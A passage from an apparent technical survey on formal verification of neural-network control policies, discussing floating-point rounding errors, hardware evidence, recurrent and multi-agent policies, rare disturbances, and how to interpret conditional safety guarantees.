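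| Method | Required knowledge of the dynamics | Error bound | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEL-∞ | The full equations | Set W of disturbances, chosen by the designer | Certain if the assumptions hold |
| VELM | Types of operation in the equations, plus data | Largest prediction error in the data | Probability of at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, with δ not calculated |
| Neural controllers from data | All terms in the equations, plus data | Total noise in the data, chosen by the designer | Certain if the assumptions hold and the gap near the equilibrium is closed |

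Wang and Zhu suggest learned models and probabilistic analysis as future work for VEL-∞, whose current guarantee has no time limit. Adding a fixed VELM-style error probability to each step would make that guarantee weaker as the number of steps grows.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a neural network as a function on real numbers, but computers usually run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that changes from run to run.

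*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for the real-number function and still be wrong about the program that runs. The paper's networks, designed to exploit this difference, misled every verifier tested. Even properties that look obvious can fail in the program. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as *x* increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes does. Tools that analyse the program code could catch such errors, but they scale poorly to large networks.

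The verifier's own calculations are another source of error. Szász and colleagues note that solvers for mixed-integer programming and SMT may use heuristics that break soundness. Methods that propagate bounds can stay sound by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Verifiers can also have bugs, so it is useful to compare independent tools, as ARCH-COMP does.

For an ordinary controller, rounding errors are usually small enough to count as part of the disturbance. One of VEL-∞'s linear rules with six state variables needs about a dozen operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, the action would be off by less than a millionth if the absolute values of the rule's terms add up to at most 2. The shuttle can tolerate an error of 0.013. But Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft certificate is only guaranteed to fall by 10⁻⁷ per step, about the size of a single 32-bit rounding error for numbers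 near 1. Rounding in the policy alone could therefore cancel the guaranteed decrease.

Designers can also include rounding in the proof from the start. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) does this for the controller's finite precision and for errors from dividing time into steps. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option, since its rounding errors have a known limit. *TAO* (2025) instead checks whether each operation's result lies within a set tolerance. According to *TAO*, software can also force identical results on different processors, but this reduces speed and takes considerable engineering work.

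### Evidence from hardware

Wang and Zhu tested VEL-∞ only in simulation, and the controllers learned from data were also tested only on numerical examples. This is common in the field. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that compute reachable sets for neural policies have mostly succeeded on small simulated problems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

The hardware results in their survey mainly come from methods with weaker guarantees. One project used probabilistic reachable sets to steer a real robot around people. Others used monitors on real robots with one or two arms. Monitors check a policy as it runs and stop it when something looks wrong. They don't need a proof about the whole closed loop, so they can work with much larger policies.

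A hardware test can check the proof's assumptions, though it can't confirm that a controller will run forever. At every step, engineers can compare the measured next state with the one the equations predict. If the difference lies outside W, the assumption is false, even if nothing went wrong in that run. VELM uses a similar check to determine when to relearn its model.

Finding no violation is weaker evidence. If violations happen independently at a constant rate, an hour without one is compatible with an average of three per hour at the 95% confidence level. The test also covers only the conditions in which it took place, so an indoor test gives little evidence about behavior in wind.

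### Memory, other agents and rare events

Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory, such as recurrent neural networks, among the problems that current verification methods handle poorly. These policies' actions depend on what they have observed before, so the verifier has to consider every internal state that a real history could produce. Suppose a network's memory consists of two numbers that always add up to 1. A box that contains all these pairs also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which never occur, so a failure there would be a false alarm. VEL-∞'s controller also has memory, but it stores only the current leg and step, so the verifier can check each possibility. Transformers are even harder to verify than recurrent networks, because their input can be a history of any length.

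In a system with several agents, proving each agent safe separately may not make the whole system safe. Two robots may each have a proof that they can enter a crossing safely if the other stays out, but they can still crash if both enter at once. One solution is to treat the other robot's behavior as a disturbance, but a bound wide enough to cover everything it might do could make the proof impossible. Another is to give each robot a contract that states what that robot guarantees and what it assumes about the other. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have not yet applied such contracts to learned policies at a practical scale.

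Worst-case proofs handle rare events poorly. Suppose a gust of 0.05 hits the shuttle once a year. If the designer leaves it out of W, the proof doesn't cover it. If the designer includes it, the proof has to allow for a gust of that size at every step, and it then fails, as shown earlier. A probabilistic model could represent how rare the gust is, but its guarantee would weaken as the task went on.

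Methods are also hard to compare on these problems. Marzari and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps. ARCH-COMP fills this gap only partly, since all its problems have time limits.

### How far to rely on a conditional guarantee

Tests depend on many of the same assumptions as a proof, so those assumptions are a weaker objection to the proof than they first appear. A million simulated runs also rely on the simulator's equations, and they cover only the disturbances that were sampled. A worst-case proof covers every sequence of disturbances in W, including a steady wind in the most harmful direction. It does not assume that disturbances are independent or follow a particular distribution.

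The proof also makes its assumptions explicit, which a record of successful test runs does not. Engineers can measure the largest disturbance, check the sensors, and investigate a failure by asking which assumption was false.

The designer chooses W, the set of disturbances the proof covers, and a smaller W makes the proof easier. A proof for a drone in almost still air may be correct but useless in practice. Readers can't tell this from the word "verified", so a guarantee is hard to judge unless it is published with the size of W and evidence that real disturbances stay inside it.

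This is especially important for tasks that never end, because the assumptions must then hold forever. If a disturbance exceeds the bound once in a million steps on average, a controller that acts ten times a second will encounter one about every 28 hours. The theorem then no longer applies to the whole run, although the controller may well recover.

The proof for each leg depends only on where the leg starts, not on how the system got there, which can help with recovery after a gust. If the gust leaves the state inside any leg's precondition, the controller can start that leg, and the guarantee applies again for as long as the assumptions hold. If the state is outside every leg's precondition, the system needs a separate backup, such as an emergency landing, with its own evidence that it works from that state.
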